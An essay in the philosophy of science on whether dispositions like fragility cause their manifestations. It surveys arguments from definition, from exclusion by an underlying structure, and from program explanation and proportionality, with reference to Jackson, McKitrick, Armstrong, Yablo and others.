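Frank Jackson, an Australian philosopher, made the argument about properties in 1995. As McKitrick reports, he accepted that some statements about causes are necessarily true, such as the one about the lethal injection. He relied instead on what he called Hume's Principle, that what a state causes is never essential to it. The substance in the syringe satisfies the principle because it could have been the same substance without doing any harm.

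Jackson thinks that fragility would violate the principle if it caused breaking. He takes it to be a second-order property, meaning the property of having some other property that meets a certain description. Being coloured is an example, since a thing is coloured if it is red, or blue, or has some other colour. Likewise, a thing is fragile if it has some property or other that leads to breaking when somebody drops it. There is no possible world (no complete way things could have been) in which a thing is fragile but has no such property. McKitrick sets out the argument in this way:

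1. If a property is causally efficacious for events of some kind, there is a possible world in which it is not.
2. If a disposition were causally efficacious for its manifestation, it would be so in every possible world.
3. Therefore no disposition is causally efficacious for its manifestation.

McKitrick's first objection is that premise 2 does not follow from Jackson's account of fragility. Let D be a disposition and M its manifestation. The account tells us that:

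(a) Necessarily, a thing has D if and only if it has some property P that is causally efficacious for M.

Now suppose, with the people Jackson is arguing against, that:

(b) This glass has D, and D is causally efficacious for M.

Jackson needs to conclude that:

(c) Necessarily, if anything has D, then D is causally efficacious for M.

But (a) only guarantees that *some* property of each fragile thing does the causing. Fragility might do the causing in this glass, while in another glass some other property does it and fragility plays no causal role. Similarly, if a shop opens only when somebody is at the till, and the owner is at the till today, it does not follow that the owner is there whenever the shop is open. We could derive (c) if we took (b) to mean that D is *necessarily* efficacious, but then we would be assuming what Jackson set out to prove.

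The logic of this objection is sound, but people who believe in powers may be uncomfortable with it. They usually think that fragility breaks glasses because of what fragility is, in which case it should do so in every glass that breaks from being fragile. If it caused one breaking but not another just like it, we would want to know what made the difference.

McKitrick also gives Jackson a weaker premise, which does follow from his account. In every possible world, a blow to a fragile thing in the right conditions causes a breaking, other things being equal. For this to conflict with Hume's Principle, Jackson would need to apply the principle to kinds of event, so that if events of one kind cause events of another, there is a possible world in which the first kind occurs and does not cause the second. Lethal injections are a counterexample, because they cause deaths in every world where they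 occur. Jackson could restrict the principle to kinds of event that we can specify without mentioning their effects, but a blow to something fragile is not of such a kind, so the restricted principle would not apply to it.

### Could negative charge fail to repel?

Hume's Principle itself is also open to doubt, and McKitrick tests it on negative charge. Negatively charged particles repel one another, presumably because of their charge. Jackson's principle implies that this is an accident of our world, and that in another possible world particles have negative charge without being disposed to repel one another. It is hard to say what those particles would have in common with electrons that would count as *charge*.

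The American philosopher Robert Stalnaker holds that we cannot separate properties such as mass, charge and impenetrability from the laws they appear in or from the powers they give to things. Sydney Shoemaker goes further and says that every property is the property it is because of "its potential for contributing to the causal powers of the things that have it". If Shoemaker is right, the molecular bonding of the glass has its causal powers essentially, just as fragility does. Anyone who ruled out fragility as a cause for this reason would have to rule out every other property too.

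Philosophers who side with Hume, such as David Lewis and D. M. Armstrong, can reply that charge has an inner nature, or quiddity, that is only contingently related to what charged things do. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a property could then give things completely different powers and still be the same property. Charge could do what mass does now. But we can say almost nothing about a quiddity except that it is identical with itself and distinct from other quiddities. Physicists could not detect one, because they study particles by bombarding them and seeing how they react. This doesn't prove that there are no quiddities, since physicists would be in the same position if there were, but it does mean that we need other grounds for accepting Hume's Principle. McKitrick finds that Jackson gives no argument for it.

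Shoemaker's view has a price as well. Coulomb's law gives the force between two charges, *q₁* and *q₂*, at a distance *r*, with *k* as a constant:

*F = k q₁q₂ / r²*

If two electrons move twice as far apart, the force between them falls to a quarter. If behaving like this is essential to charge, the law holds in every possible world that contains charge. Many people find this hard to believe, because it seems the force could have fallen to an eighth instead. A follower of Shoemaker has to say that the particles in such a world would have a different property that resembles charge.

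Hume was right that nobody can work out effects by inspecting causes, but this does not rule out a necessary tie between a power and its effect. Coulomb had to measure the force between electric charges, and he would have had to measure it even if the law could not have been otherwise. Similarly, most philosophers now accept that water could not have been anything but H₂O, though chemists took a long time to discover that it is H₂O.

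We can answer Jackson about fragility without settling what charge is. Bradley points out that the fundamental laws of nature might be contingent even if some higher-level laws are necessary because of how we pick out the properties in them. In a world with different physics, the material of a wine glass might be as tough as steel. A glass made of it would not be fragile there, but other things would be. So the connection between the structure of the glass and its breaking is still contingent, as Hume would want, even though fragile things tend to break in every world that has them.

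### Vases that fall and do not break

Kistler's own reply, in *The Material Mind*, challenges premise 1 of the original argument. He says the meaning of "fragile" implies only that a fragile vase breaks in normal conditions when it falls onto a hard surface. Conditions might not be normal, because the surface might be mounted on springs that absorb the shock, or the vase and the surface might contain powerful magnets that repel each other. These are masks, like the packing around the glass. So it does not follow by definition that a fragile vase broke when it fell onto a hard surface. Its breaking is a contingent fact, and its fragility may have helped to cause it.

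Bradley doubts that such qualifications help. If we define pain as the property that makes people wince unless they want to hide their feelings, then "pain makes people wince unless they want to hide their feelings" is as trivial as the simpler sentence. McKitrick objects instead that we may need to say "other things being equal" about ordinary causal connections too, so needing to say it does not distinguish a definitional connection from a causal one.

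Both points are fair, but Kistler can still base a reply on the word "normal". If "normal conditions" means those in which fragile things break, the qualified sentence is trivial, but we cannot tell from the definition whether conditions were normal when the vase fell. If we instead list the conditions, such as a rigid floor, a drop of one metre and no magnets, the list may be incomplete, and then the sentence is not true by definition. So an ordinary description of a fall never logically guarantees a breaking.

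The reply does not cover every power. Bradley quotes a version of the argument about "sure-fire" dispositions, which always produce their manifestation when the stimulus occurs. A philosopher can invent one by writing every exception into its description, which leaves no abnormal conditions for Kistler to appeal to. For these dispositions we have to rely instead on Davidson's point that one thing can cause another even when their descriptions are linked by definition.

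### What is left of the argument

An example of Block's own reveals another weakness in the argument. As McKitrick reports it, a metal rod heats up and sets off a bomb. Because of the rod's composition, its electrical conductivity rises whenever its thermal conductivity does. The bomb would not have exploded if the electrical conductivity had not risen, but it was the rise in thermal conductivity that helped cause the explosion. Block wanted to show that an effect can depend on a property that does not help to cause it. But thermal conductivity is itself a disposition, to conduct heat, and nothing in its definition connects it with explosions. The argument from definition therefore gives us no reason to deny that it helped cause this one. Yet it can only have done so by letting heat through to the bomb, which is its manifestation. If we say that conductivity cannot cause the flow of heat,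 we will have trouble explaining how it helped cause the explosion.

An opponent can answer that the structure of the metal caused both the flow and the explosion, and that we mention conductivity only for convenience. This may be right, but it is a different objection that does not depend on definitions.

Beebee (2017), in *Epiphenomenalism for Functionalists*, thinks that the trouble with powers is of this second sort and would remain even if powers were only contingently connected with their effects. Suppose that Jagbir smiles at Jake, who smiles back. What Jagbir did was also a case of smiling-or-climbing-Everest, and if she had done neither, Jake would not have smiled. This dependence is contingent, and no definition connects Everest with Jake's smile. But we would not list smiling-or-climbing-Everest as a cause alongside smiling, because that would count the same cause twice.

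Beebee holds that we count twice in the same way if we list both a sleeper's taking something with a certain chemistry and his taking something soporific as causes of his sleep. Dispositions are, in her word, "cheap", because we can make one up for any cause and effect. For example, the pillowcases on her washing line are disposed to move exactly as they do when they hang exactly so in exactly that wind. It would be absurd to add every such disposition to the list of causes.

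The pillowcase example shows that some dispositions are mere by-products of describing what happened. Fragility is less clearly one of them, because we can attribute it to a glass before anything happens and use it to predict what many kinds of blows would do. McKitrick later argued, in *Are Dispositions Causally Relevant?*, that the most independently plausible accounts of causal relevance count dispositions as relevant. Beebee grants that her argument does not apply to dispositions that have no causal basis. Some philosophers believe charge is one of these, but she suspects that fragility would be in difficulty even on their view.

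So the definition of "dormitive" does not prevent dormitivity from causing sleep. Beebee's complaint about double-counting is more serious, but it applies only if opium's chemistry is sufficient to cause the sleep and is a different property from opium's dormitivity.

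## The argument that the underlying structure does all the causal work

The molecular bonding of a wine glass, together with a sharp blow, is enough to break it. If the glass's fragility is a different property from the bonding, it is hard to see what is left for fragility to do. Prior, Pargetter and Jackson (1982), in *Three theses about dispositions*, turned this thought into an argument. They defended three claims:

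- **The causal thesis:** every disposition has a causal basis.
- **The distinctness thesis:** a disposition is not identical with its causal basis.
- **The impotence thesis:** a disposition does nothing to bring about its manifestation.

They derive the impotence thesis from the other two. The basis of the glass's fragility, together with the blow, fully accounts for the breaking, so "there is nothing left for any other properties of the object to do". Fragility is one of those other properties, so it does nothing to cause the breaking. This reasoning does not depend on how we define "fragile", so the replies to the definitional argument do not affect it.

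### Why every disposition should have a basis

Suppose that the world is deterministic and that somebody knocks a glass. The laws of nature and the circumstances determine whether it breaks. Prior and colleagues say that if it does not break, it was not fragile. If it does, some earlier condition was sufficient for the breaking and produced it, and the causal basis is whatever the glass contributed to that condition. They extend the thesis to dispositions that involve chance. If a drug puts seven patients in ten to sleep, purely by chance, the causal basis of its power to do so is the property that gives it this probability of working.

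The argument assumes that a glass is fragile only if it would break when knocked. This is the simple conditional analysis again, and a glass in packing material is a counterexample. The fault is minor, because the wrapped glass presumably has a basis for its fragility too. McKitrick finds more serious gaps. Determinism means that the same conditions always lead to the same result, which does not imply that every event has a cause. In a world where it is a law of nature that a flash occurs in empty space once an hour, anyone who knew the laws and the time of the last flash could predict the next one, though nothing need cause it. Even if the breaking does have a cause, that cause might lie outside the object, as when a devil cracks the ice under a walker's feet. If the cause lies in the object, it might be the fragility itself.

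These gaps hardly matter for glass, because we know roughly what the basis is. A blow warps the glass and strains the bonds between its atoms until some break, which causes more to break in a chain reaction. The gaps do matter if we ask whether *every* disposition must have a basis, including those of an electron.

### Why the basis should be a different property

Eggshells are fragile too, but they have a different structure from glass. Call the structure that makes the glass fragile α and the one that makes the eggshell fragile β. If fragility were identical with both α and β, then α and β would be the same structure, and they are not. This is the argument from multiple realisation, which relies on the fact that one disposition can have different causal bases in different things.

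Prior and colleagues borrow an argument about names from the American philosopher Saul Kripke to address the case where a disposition has only one basis in the actual world. A *rigid designator* is an expression that refers to the same thing in every possible world where that thing exists. "Molière" is rigid, because it still refers to the same man when we discuss what would have happened if he had become an upholsterer like his father. "The author of *Le Malade imaginaire*" is not, because somebody else might have written the play. If two rigid designators refer to the same thing, they could not have referred to different things, so any true identity statement connecting them is necessarily true.

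Suppose that "fragility" and "structure α" are both rigid, and that every fragile thing in our world happens to have α. There could still have been fragile things with some other structure. So in some possible world fragility is not α, and because both names are rigid, it is not α in our world either.

Kripke explained how such reasoning can mislead us. When we seem to imagine heat that isn't the motion of molecules, he held, we are really imagining something else that causes the *sensation* of heat. A defender of the identity might similarly say that things without α would only behave as if they were fragile. Prior and colleagues reply that the sensation is only a sign of heat, whereas breaking when struck is part of what "fragile" means. This seems right at least about eggshells, since nobody thinks they only behave as if they were fragile.

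They also argue that a thing could have α without being fragile, because some other structure inside it might override the effect of α. McKitrick answers that internal supports may only mask the fragility of a glass, as packing material does. If the supports really make the glass tough, α was not sufficient for breaking, and we were wrong to call it the basis.

McKitrick objects more generally that these arguments establish only a weaker claim than the distinctness thesis. If fragility has several bases, it cannot be identical with all of them, but this does not show that a disposition such as electric charge, for which nobody has found even one separate basis, must be distinct from whatever causes its manifestations.

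### The exclusion principle

Even if fragility and bonding are different properties, both might help to break the glass. The argument therefore needs a further premise, which McKitrick makes explicit:

1. The molecular bonding of the glass is the causal basis of its fragility.
2. The bonding and the fragility are different properties.
3. The bonding and a hard enough blow are together sufficient to break the glass.
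4. If those two are sufficient, the fragility does not help to break it.
5. Therefore the fragility does not help to break the glass.

Premise 4 is an instance of the *exclusion principle*, according to which, if certain properties are sufficient to bring about an effect, no other property helps to bring it about.

Without qualification, the principle would make the bonding idle as well as the fragility, because fragility and the blow are also sufficient for breaking, at least when nothing interferes. Prior and colleagues avoid this problem by distinguishing "operative" sufficient conditions from others. They count the bonding as operative but not the fragility, and they assume that no event has more than one operative sufficient condition.

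We then need a reason to think that fragility does not itself cause the breaking. The second-order theory of dispositions, which Prior and Jackson went on to develop, supplies one. If being fragile is only having some property that leads to breaking, then in the glass that property is the bonding. The bonding causes the breaking, and the glass counts as fragile because it has a property that does this.

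The philosopher Jaegwon Kim used similar reasoning about mental states, which are also second-order properties as functionalists define them. McKitrick illustrates the idea with Ned Block's example of a machine that sells a drink for ten cents. When the machine is at rest, a five-cent coin moves it to a second state without releasing a drink. Another five-cent coin then releases a drink and returns the machine to rest. Being in the second state might consist in the position of a steel gear in one machine and of a wooden lever in another. When the wooden machine releases a drink, the lever's position seems to be the whole cause, and being "in the second state" seems to add nothing.

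If thirst is related to the brain as the second state is related to the lever, then the state of the brain moves the hand towards the water, and thirst does not. Few people can believe that thirst has never made anybody drink. Some philosophers take this as a reason to look for a mistake in the argument about fragility, and others as a reason to deny that thirst is a second-order property. (Stephen Yablo's reply is that a mental event may have a better claim to be the cause than its physical basis.)

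### Identifying the disposition with its basis

D. M. Armstrong rejected the distinctness thesis. He reasoned that brittleness is by definition whatever property makes things break when struck. A certain microstructure turns out to do this, so brittleness is that microstructure. Kistler reports in *The Material Mind* that Armstrong's model was the gene. Genes are by definition the things that play the main part in passing on hereditary characteristics. Biologists found that sections of DNA play that part, and nobody takes this to show that genes have no causal role.

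If Armstrong is right, brittleness helps to break the glass because the microstructure does. The exclusion principle does not make us choose between them, because they are one property described in two ways. He can also answer the argument from rigid designation, because he holds that the identity is contingent. A different property might have played the role, and brittleness would then have been that property. In effect, he treats "brittleness" like "the author of *Le Malade imaginaire*", which could have applied to someone else, and not like the name "Molière".

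Multiple realisation is harder for Armstrong to explain. The natural reply is that "fragile" covers several properties, much as "jade" covers two minerals. The glass has one kind of fragility and the eggshell another, and each kind is identical with its own basis. But the glass and the eggshell also seem to share something, which is why we pack both carefully. Armstrong can say that each has some property or other that makes it break easily, but this is the second-order property that Prior and Jackson call fragility. So the two sides largely agree about what the glass is like, and disagree about which of its properties we mention when we say that it broke because it was fragile. If we mention its structure under another name, we mention a cause, but the exclusion argument still applies if we mention what the glass shares with the eggshell.

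In 1998, Stephen Mumford tried to keep the shared property without denying it a causal role. He identified each *instance* of a disposition with an instance of its basis. On his view, this glass's fragility is its having α, and this eggshell's fragility is its having β. It does not follow that α is β, because the glass's fragility and the eggshell's fragility are different instances. Cynthia and Graham MacDonald had already argued similarly about mental properties, holding that instances, rather than general properties, are causes. Philosophers also call such instances tropes. An example is the particular redness of one apple, which on this view is the same thing as the apple's specific shade of red.

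Prior objected in 1985 that it is unclear what an instance is if one thing can be an instance of two different properties. McKitrick illustrates the problem with an example adapted from Yablo. A parcel weighing 21 pounds tips a crude scale that indicates only whether a parcel weighs over 20 pounds. According to the instance view, the parcel's weighing over 20 pounds is the same instance as its weighing 21 pounds, so its weighing over 20 pounds tipped the scale. But its weighing *less than 30 pounds* is also that same instance, so that tipped the scale too. This is hard to accept, since a feather also weighs less than 30 pounds.

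We might reply that the instance tipped the scale in virtue of being a weight over 20 pounds, not a weight under 30. That is surely correct, but then we have to ask whether the glass's bonding broke it in virtue of being an instance of fragility, which is the kind of question that appealing to instances was supposed to remove. The same difficulty arises with metals, in which electrical and thermal conductivity have the same basis. If each instance of conductivity in a metal rod is identical with the instance of that basis, then the rod's electrical conductivity set off Block's bomb as much as its thermal conductivity did.

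Critics have also argued that moving from properties to instances does not avoid the problem of multiple realisation, because one object can have two bases for the same disposition at once. A sleeping pill might contain full doses of two different sedatives. If the pill's dormitivity is identical to its containing the first drug, and also to its containing the second, then containing the first is the same as containing the second, which is false. Mumford could say that the pill's dormitivity is its containing *both* drugs. But if Maria is immune to the first drug and Tom to the second, the pill still puts each of them to sleep. If its power to do so is its containing both drugs, then the first drug helped to put Maria to sleep, although it has no effect on her.

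One could also answer that the pill has two dormitivities, one for each drug. This is consistent, but anyone willing to say it could have said from the start that glasses and eggshells have different kinds of fragility, and kept Armstrong's simpler theory. There may be other reasons to prefer instances to general properties, but multiple realisation does not seem to be a good one.

### Fragility as a list of structures

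McKitrick also considers identifying fragility with a disjunctive property, that of having α *or* β *or* any other structure that makes things fragile. This works most easily on a conception of properties that McKitrick takes from David Lewis, in which any set of actual and possible things corresponds to exactly one property. If the list of structures is complete, the things that have one of them are the same as the things that have some property that makes them fragile, so the disjunctive property is identical to the second-order property.

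Lewis and Kim both doubt that a property so miscellaneous could be a cause. McKitrick answers that an "or" in the description does not make a property miscellaneous. Every cat is either male or female, but being a cat is not a miscellaneous property. Opiates differ in their chemical constituents and structure, but pharmacologists have good reason to class them together because they all bind to the same kind of receptor in the brain. Other dispositions are harder to defend in this way. Suppose that things can provoke an animal by their colour, smell or movement. The property of being red, smelling of blood or swaying is unlikely to appear in any law of nature.

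So this approach would answer the argument for some dispositions but not others, and we would have to examine them one at a time. It might work for opium's power to make people sleep if we take that to be a power to act on those receptors. If it is a power to cause sleep by any means, it looks more like provocativeness, since very different substances can make people sleepy.

The exclusion principle implies that even a well-behaved disjunctive property is causally irrelevant to the glass's breaking, because having α is sufficient for the glass to break when struck, and having α or β is a different property from having α. McKitrick concludes that we should reject the principle.

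### Can the disposition and its basis both be causes?

If two assassins shoot a man through the heart at the same moment, and either shot would have killed him, philosophers say his death is overdetermined. This can happen occasionally, but it would be a strange coincidence if every death had two such causes. So Block thinks that if dispositions and their bases both caused the same effects, the world would contain "bizarre, systematic over-determination".

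Jonathan Schaffer replied in 2003 that overdetermination is routine. His example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, is a big round rock that breaks a window. Either half of the rock would have been enough to break the window, so the breaking had two sufficient causes. Dividing the rock along a different line gives two others. The halves of a rock naturally arrive together, so this requires no coincidence. An event can therefore have more than one operative sufficient condition, contrary to the assumption that Prior and colleagues needed.

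But fragility and bonding are not related as the two halves of a rock are. Each half has its own mass and momentum, so if we threw only one, the window would still break. We cannot take away the bonding of the glass and leave its fragility to cause the break by itself. Schaffer's example removes an obstacle to counting fragility as a cause, but it gives us no reason to count it as one.

According to the Encyclopedia, Bradley Rives has restated the argument so that it no longer assumes that a disposition cannot be an overdetermining cause. One way to avoid that assumption is to allow an effect any number of sufficient causes, provided that each contributes something of its own. Both halves of the rock meet this condition, because each pushes on the window. So does the bonding of the glass, because the bonds give way under strain. If fragility is only the property of having something that gives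 way, it adds nothing to what the bonding contributes. Schaffer's rock example does not refute an argument of this kind. The argument still depends on the second-order theory, though, and Armstrong, who identifies fragility with the bonding, would answer that they make the same contribution.

McKitrick objects to the exclusion principle on other grounds. We are right to be suspicious of too many coincidences between separate events, such as two shots, but the bonding and the fragility are properties of a single glass, and a single thing always has many properties that go together. A crimson cape that provokes a bull is also red and coloured, and its surface reflects light in a particular way. The exclusion principle implies that at most one of these properties helped to provoke the bull, but it is not clear which one we should choose, or what fact could make that choice correct. Similarly,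 McKitrick wants to say that the parcel's weighing 21 pounds and its weighing over 20 pounds both tipped the scale, and there seems to be no good reason not to.

This is a convincing objection to the principle, but it does not show that fragility is a cause. An object that weighs 21 pounds also weighs less than 30 pounds, but weighing less than 30 pounds does not tip scales. To show that fragility is like weighing over 20 pounds instead, we would need an account of what makes a property causally efficacious. McKitrick admits to having no complete account, but anyone who claims to know that dispositions are not causes needs one just as much.

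Someone might defend the exclusion principle by saying that only the most basic properties are causes, but then the bonding would be causally idle too. It depends on how electrons and atomic nuclei attract and repel one another, so only the properties of those particles would be causes. The same would be true of every macroscopic property. Prior and colleagues wanted to show that fragility is idle *because* the bonding is not, but on this defence both are idle.

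### Dispositions without a basis

The argument does not apply to *bare* dispositions, which have no basis distinct from themselves. The usual candidates are electric charge and spin. An electron is disposed to repel other electrons. In experiments it behaves like a point without parts, so it seems to have no inner structure that could explain the repulsion in the way that the bonding explains why the glass breaks. If the electron's charge is a disposition and nothing underlies it, the charge is the only thing in the electron that could produce the repulsion.

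Neil Williams doubts that we can draw this conclusion. If an electron has no parts, its charge does not depend on how its parts are arranged, but it might still depend on a categorical property of the electron as a whole. Physicists describe particles only by their dispositions, but this may only reflect how they have to study them. Williams is right that physics does not prove that charge is bare, but it does not support the causal thesis either. With glass, people looked for a basis and found one, whereas the main reason to believe that the electron has a further property is the philosophical conviction that it must have one.

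One source of that conviction is the idea that truths need something in the world to make them true. A sugar cube that never gets wet would have dissolved in water, and Armstrong would ask what in the actual world makes this so. We can point to how the sugar's molecules hold together. If its solubility were bare, we could point only to the solubility. McKitrick sees nothing wrong with this, because if solubility is a real property of the cube, it is as much a part of the actual world as the cube's shape. Anyone who refuses to count it has assumed that dispositions are not real unless something else underlies them.

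McKitrick also asks what we would say if we had an almost complete list of an object's properties and none of them explained why it always reacts to a certain stimulus in a certain way. We would naturally say that the object has a disposition we cannot explain, and it would be odd to deny that it has the disposition.

Bare dispositions also matter to the argument about glass, because the bases that scientists find often turn out to be dispositions themselves. Armstrong noticed that describing molecular bonding already involves saying what the bonded things are disposed to do. If dispositions are impotent, so is the bonding, and we must look for the real cause in whatever underlies it. P. F. Strawson expected this search to end with properties such as force, mass, impenetrability and electric charge, which seem to be entirely dispositional. Simon Blackburn wrote that "science finds only dispositional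 properties all the way down".

If they are right and no disposition is a cause, then there are no causes at the fundamental level. There are none at higher levels either, since, according to the argument, the effects of every disposition are really caused by the property underlying it. We would have to conclude that nothing in the glass helped to break it.

Prior and colleagues can escape this result by insisting that categorical properties underlie charge and mass, a possibility Williams leaves open. They could also restrict the impotence thesis to dispositions that have a separate basis, so that charge repels electrons but fragility does not break glasses. The restricted thesis is more plausible, but it no longer says that dispositions are idle *because they are dispositions*. Fragility would be idle because it belongs to a large object made of smaller ones, and the shape of a key would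 be idle for the same reason.

### What each theory implies about causing

Armstrong and his opponents both assume that only the microscopic structure of the glass can have any effects, an assumption Kistler wants to reject in *The Material Mind*. They disagree about whether fragility is identical with that structure, and so has its effects, or is distinct from it, and so has none. Kim later makes the same assumption in his theory of reduction. On that theory, to call a glass fragile is to say that it has some property that plays a certain role, but the property that plays it is microscopic.

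Kistler replies that a property can be causally efficacious without being microscopic. Calling a property "dispositional" or "categorical" only says how we are describing it, and many properties admit both descriptions. Temperature is one of them. For an ideal gas, the pressure *p* depends on the amount of gas *n*, the temperature *T*, the volume *V* and a constant *R*:

*p = nRT / V*

We can describe a gas's temperature as a disposition to have a certain pressure at a given volume. If we halve the volume at the same temperature, the pressure doubles. But temperature belongs to the gas as a whole, not to any one molecule. Likewise, molecular biologists can explain an organism's capacity to pass on hereditary traits by describing its DNA, but the capacity belongs to the organism. Fragility could also be a property of the whole glass, explained by the arrangement of its molecules but not identical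 to that arrangement.

This would make fragility a cause in its own right, and it fits how we talk about people, since we attribute intelligence to them and not to their neurons. But we can still ask what a property of the whole glass adds to what its molecules already cause. Kistler therefore needs an answer to the exclusion principle as much as McKitrick does.

The main theories have these consequences for the glass:

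| Theory | What fragility is | Whether it helps to break the glass |
|---|---|---|
| Second-order theory (Prior and colleagues) | Having some property or other that makes a thing break when struck | No, if the exclusion principle or something like it is true |
| Identity theory (Armstrong) | The microstructure, which we describe by its effects | Yes, because the microstructure does |
| Instance identity (Mumford) | A shared property, each instance of which is an instance of some basis | The instance does, but it may not do so in virtue of being fragility |
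| Disjunctive theory (an option in McKitrick) | Having one of a list of structures | Only if the list forms a natural kind and the exclusion principle is false |
| Large-scale property (Kistler) | A property of the whole glass, distinct from its microstructure | Yes, if the exclusion principle is false |
| Bare disposition | A property with no separate basis, which is plausible for charge but not for fragility | Yes, if anything in the object does |

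Philosophers still disagree about whether a disposition is identical to its basis, and Friend and Kimpton-Nye leave the question open in *Dispositions and Powers* (2023). They see the attraction of identifying the two, since the disposition would then have the causal role of its basis without any overdetermination. But they also sympathise with Prior, Pargetter and Jackson about multiple realisation, because opioids are not the only things that make people sleepy.

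Of these theories, only the second-order theory makes it easy to argue that fragility causes nothing, and even Jackson does not conclude that we should stop mentioning it. He grants that fragility is causally relevant to the breaking but denies that it is efficacious. When we hear that the glass broke because it was fragile, we learn that it broke because of its own nature and not because somebody struck it in a peculiar way.

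## How a disposition could explain without doing the causing

If fragility did nothing to break the glass, Jackson has to say how we can learn anything about the breaking from hearing that the glass was fragile. He and the Irish philosopher Philip Pettit answered in 1990 with what they called *program explanation*. They held that a property can explain an event by ensuring that some other property is present, which causes the event. The name comes from computing, where a program ensures that certain electrical changes take place inside a computer, and those changes light up the screen.

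### The flask that cracks

Jackson and Pettit imagine that someone seals water in a flask and heats it until the water boils and the flask cracks. A bond in the glass broke because a particular molecule hit it with enough momentum, and the crack spread from there. But people would normally say that the flask cracked because the water was boiling. Jackson and Pettit think this is a good explanation, although the boiling did not push on the glass in addition to the molecule. Their reasoning has three steps:

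1. One molecule broke the bond because of its position and momentum.
2. The boiling of the water made it practically certain that some molecule or other would have a suitable position and momentum.
3. So the boiling explains the cracking, although the molecule did the work.

In their terms, the boiling "programs for" the cracking. The water's boiling consists in what its molecules are doing at the time, so it is not an earlier link in the same causal chain, as lighting the gas under the flask was.

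If the molecule that broke the bond had gone slightly to the left, another would have cracked the flask a moment later. We can work this out from the fact that the water was boiling, but not from the exact path of one molecule. If we knew only that path, we might think the cracking was a fluke. Knowing that the water was boiling also helps us see how to save the next flask, by turning down the heat or taking out the stopper.

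The same steps apply to fragility. The wine glass's molecular bonding gave way under the blow. The glass's fragility ensured that it had this structure or some other that would give way under such a blow. So fragility programs for the breaking, and when we learn that the glass was fragile, we learn that it would also have broken if it had had a different brittle structure, which somebody who knew only how these particular bonds gave way would not know.

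"Ensured" is a little strong, because a fragile glass in packing material doesn't break when struck. A fink could also keep an unwrapped glass from breaking by changing its structure just before the hammer landed. Only if the glass keeps its structure and nothing interferes does fragility ensure that it breaks when struck.

A more serious difficulty is that the two cases differ at the second step. Nothing in the meaning of "boiling" mentions cracks, so people had to find out that boiling water can crack a sealed flask. But on Jackson's own theory, a fragile thing is by definition one that has some property that leads to breaking. In *Program explanation and higher-order properties*, Bliss and Fernandez distinguish higher-level properties from higher-order ones. They argue that Jackson and Pettit's framework can show why explanations that cite higher-level properties are independent of lower-level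 science, but can't show this for explanations that cite higher-order properties. Boiling seems to be a higher-level property, since it belongs to the water as a whole and not to any molecule. Fragility, as Jackson understands it, is a higher-order property, the property of having some other property. If Bliss and Fernandez are right, the flask example supports Jackson's account of the glass less than he needs it to.

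### Information about causes

David Lewis had a simpler account of how a disposition can explain. He held that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. That information may be only that the history included some cause of a certain kind. For example, a coroner who announces that a man died of poison has explained his death, even if the laboratory has not yet identified the poison. She has ruled out a heart attack and told the police to look for something he swallowed or inhaled.

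We can treat "fragile" like "poisonous", since both are disposition words. When we hear that a glass broke because it was fragile, we learn that some property of the glass combined with the blow to break it, but not which property. Lewis did not think that the disposition was itself one of the causes. McKitrick quotes his remark that a disposition is "too disjunctive and too extrinsic" for that. It is disjunctive because it covers many structures, and extrinsic presumably because the laws of nature, and not the glass alone, determine which structures lead to breaking.

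On Lewis's view, fragility can explain without guaranteeing anything. But his view also allows explanations that cite properties irrelevant to the effect. McKitrick imagines that Johnny owns a white baseball and a yellow foam ball, and that somebody explains a broken window by saying that he threw the white one. If we know about the two balls, this is useful information about the causal history. But the ball's whiteness played no part in breaking the window, and we mention it only to identify the ball.

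A sceptic might say that "fragile" works in the same way, by identifying a structure that did the breaking. But making the glass less fragile may prevent the same blow from breaking it, whereas painting the baseball yellow won't stop it from breaking the window.

### Changing the property to see what happens

Some philosophers think that making this sort of difference is all a property has to do to be a cause. The simplest test for it is counterfactual:

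*If a property P is causally efficacious for an event, then the event would not have happened if P had been absent.*

Dispositions easily pass a counterfactual test of efficacy. If a tablet had not been soluble, for example, it would not have dissolved in the water. As McKitrick observes, people who deny that dispositions are efficacious must therefore have a stricter test in mind.

Philosophers have good reason to want a stricter test for causation than counterfactual dependence, because too many things pass that test. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II*, a survey of the debate, discusses a plant that dies because nobody waters it. The plant would have lived if the Queen of England had watered it, but we would not ordinarily count her failure to do so as a cause of its death. We blame the gardener, although the plant's survival depended on both of them in the same way. Only some of the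 ways things might have gone seem to be relevant, and the Queen's watering the plant does not seem to be one of them.

The philosopher James Woodward instead connects causes with experiments. On his view, a property causes an effect if we could change the effect by *intervening* on the property, which means changing the property in a way that doesn't alter the effect by some other route. Suppose a manufacturer makes two batches of glasses with the same shape and thickness, and toughens one batch by heating the glasses and then quickly chilling their surfaces. We hit a glass from each batch equally hard, and only the ordinary one breaks. If we get the same result many times with a carefully chosen blow, we have the kind of evidence that would persuade an engineer that fragility matters to whether a glass breaks.

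The sceptic will object that toughening also changes the structure of the glass, so the experiment may show only that the structure matters. Interventionists usually answer that we cannot make a glass less fragile without changing something else about it. Similarly, we cannot reduce the total of a restaurant bill without changing an item on it, but the total still makes a difference to whether we can pay.

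This answer is reasonable, but it does not yet give fragility any advantage over the structure. To find one, we need to consider a case where the structure changes but the glass stays fragile.

### The pigeon and the scarlet target

In 1992 Stephen Yablo imagined a pigeon, Sophie, trained to peck only at red things. Sophie sees a scarlet target and pecks. We could say she pecked because the target was red or because it was scarlet. Woodward's *Proportionality* (2021) reports that Yablo thought the first explanation at least preferable, and went on to argue that it is true and the second false. Sophie would have pecked at crimson too, so "scarlet" is too specific. "Coloured" would be too general, since she would not have pecked at blue. Yablo calls a cause *proportional* to its effect if it includes enough to bring about the effect and nothing more.

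Fragility is related to the structure of the glass somewhat as red is related to scarlet. Suppose our glass has structure α, and that another structure, β, would make it equally fragile. The table shows what happens when each property is changed and the blow stays the same.

| Change | Sophie's target | The glass |
|---|---|---|
| None | Scarlet and red: she pecks | Structure α and fragile: it breaks |
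| The specific property changes and the general one stays | Crimson and still red: she pecks | Structure β and still fragile: it breaks |
| Both change | Blue: she does not peck | Toughened: it does not break |
| The general property changes and the specific one stays | Impossible, because scarlet things are red | Impossible under the same laws of nature, if α is enough to make a glass fragile |

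Whether the glass breaks varies with whether it is fragile, not with whether it has α. This suggests that fragility is a better candidate than α for the cause.

List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, use a similar idea against the claim that an underlying structure always excludes higher-level properties from being causes. On their account, a cause has to make a difference to its effect, so that in the relevant situations the effect occurs when the cause is present and does not occur when it is absent. They conclude that the exclusion principle is true in some cases and false in others.

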